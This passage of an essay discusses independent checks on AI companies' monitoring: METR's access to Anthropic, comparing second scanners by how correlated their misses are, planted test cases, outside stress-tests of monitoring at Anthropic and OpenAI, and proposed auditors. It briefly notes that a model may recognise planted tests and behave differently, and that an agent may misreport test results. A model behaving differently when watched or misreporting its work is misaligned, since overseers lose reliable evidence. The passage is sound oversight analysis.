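METR has nevertheless been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not answer the objection about authority, because METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence.

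Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It also announces that a METR team will get employee-like access, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A repeatable test would let a second evaluator check the first one's results. Hugging Face is itself in early discussions with Anthropic about such work.

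### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reader from another model family | Self-involvement and preference for similar models | Both families miss the same things |
| An outside evaluator | The company's interest in the result | The company controls access and publication |
| Planted test cases | Measuring misses, including shared ones | Real misconduct differs from the planted kind |
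| A measurement without a model | Any of the three failures, for the fact it measures | It may measure the wrong thing |

A company's best second reader is not always the most accurate model. Suppose the first scanner misses 20 of 100 bad transcripts. A newer model from the same family misses only 15, but all 15 are among those 20, so together they miss 15. A weaker model from another family misses 40, but its errors are independent of the first scanner's, so together they miss about eight. The weaker model may raise more false alarms, which take up staff time, and the company has to check that its errors are independent, since a different brand name doesn't show that they are.

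The company can check this with planted cases, by giving both scanners the same 100 transcripts that it knows are bad. If each misses 20 and both miss the same 15, the correlation between their misses is (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.69, and the second scanner adds little. As in ordinary scanner validation, planted cases cover only misconduct that somebody has thought of. If the model under test can recognise them as tests, it may also behave differently on them than it does elsewhere.

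Outsiders can design harder cases than the people who built a monitoring system, and they have less reason to want it to pass. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR says the evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. These results are stronger evidence than a review of documents because the evaluators tested the systems directly.

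For a fuller and more regular check, the Oxford and SaferAI team proposes that the company publish aggregated or redacted indicators and give the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This would keep trade secrets from competitors while letting someone outside the company judge its evidence too. The auditor would still need staff to examine the data, and the legal power to get it if the company refused.

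For simple facts, an overseer can avoid the problem by using a measurement that no model prepares. If an agent reports that all 20 tests pass, the overseer can rerun them on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. The result does not depend on the agent's honesty or on a second model's interpretation. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the rerun may only confirm the agent's own mistaken idea of what the program should do, as with the time zones.

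Human judgement is not necessarily independent either. Benchmarks could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached an important capability threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its staff, who were judging their own employer's model. None of the 16 respondents believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. When METR criticised the earlier risk report in May, it also listed a staff survey's sample size and framing among the problems.

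The owner of the vault could open the door on random days and pick up the diamond. Each visit takes more effort than watching the video, but the visits would show how often the video is wrong. This works because a person can recognise a diamond, but nobody has a comparably direct test for whether a large program written by an agent is safe.
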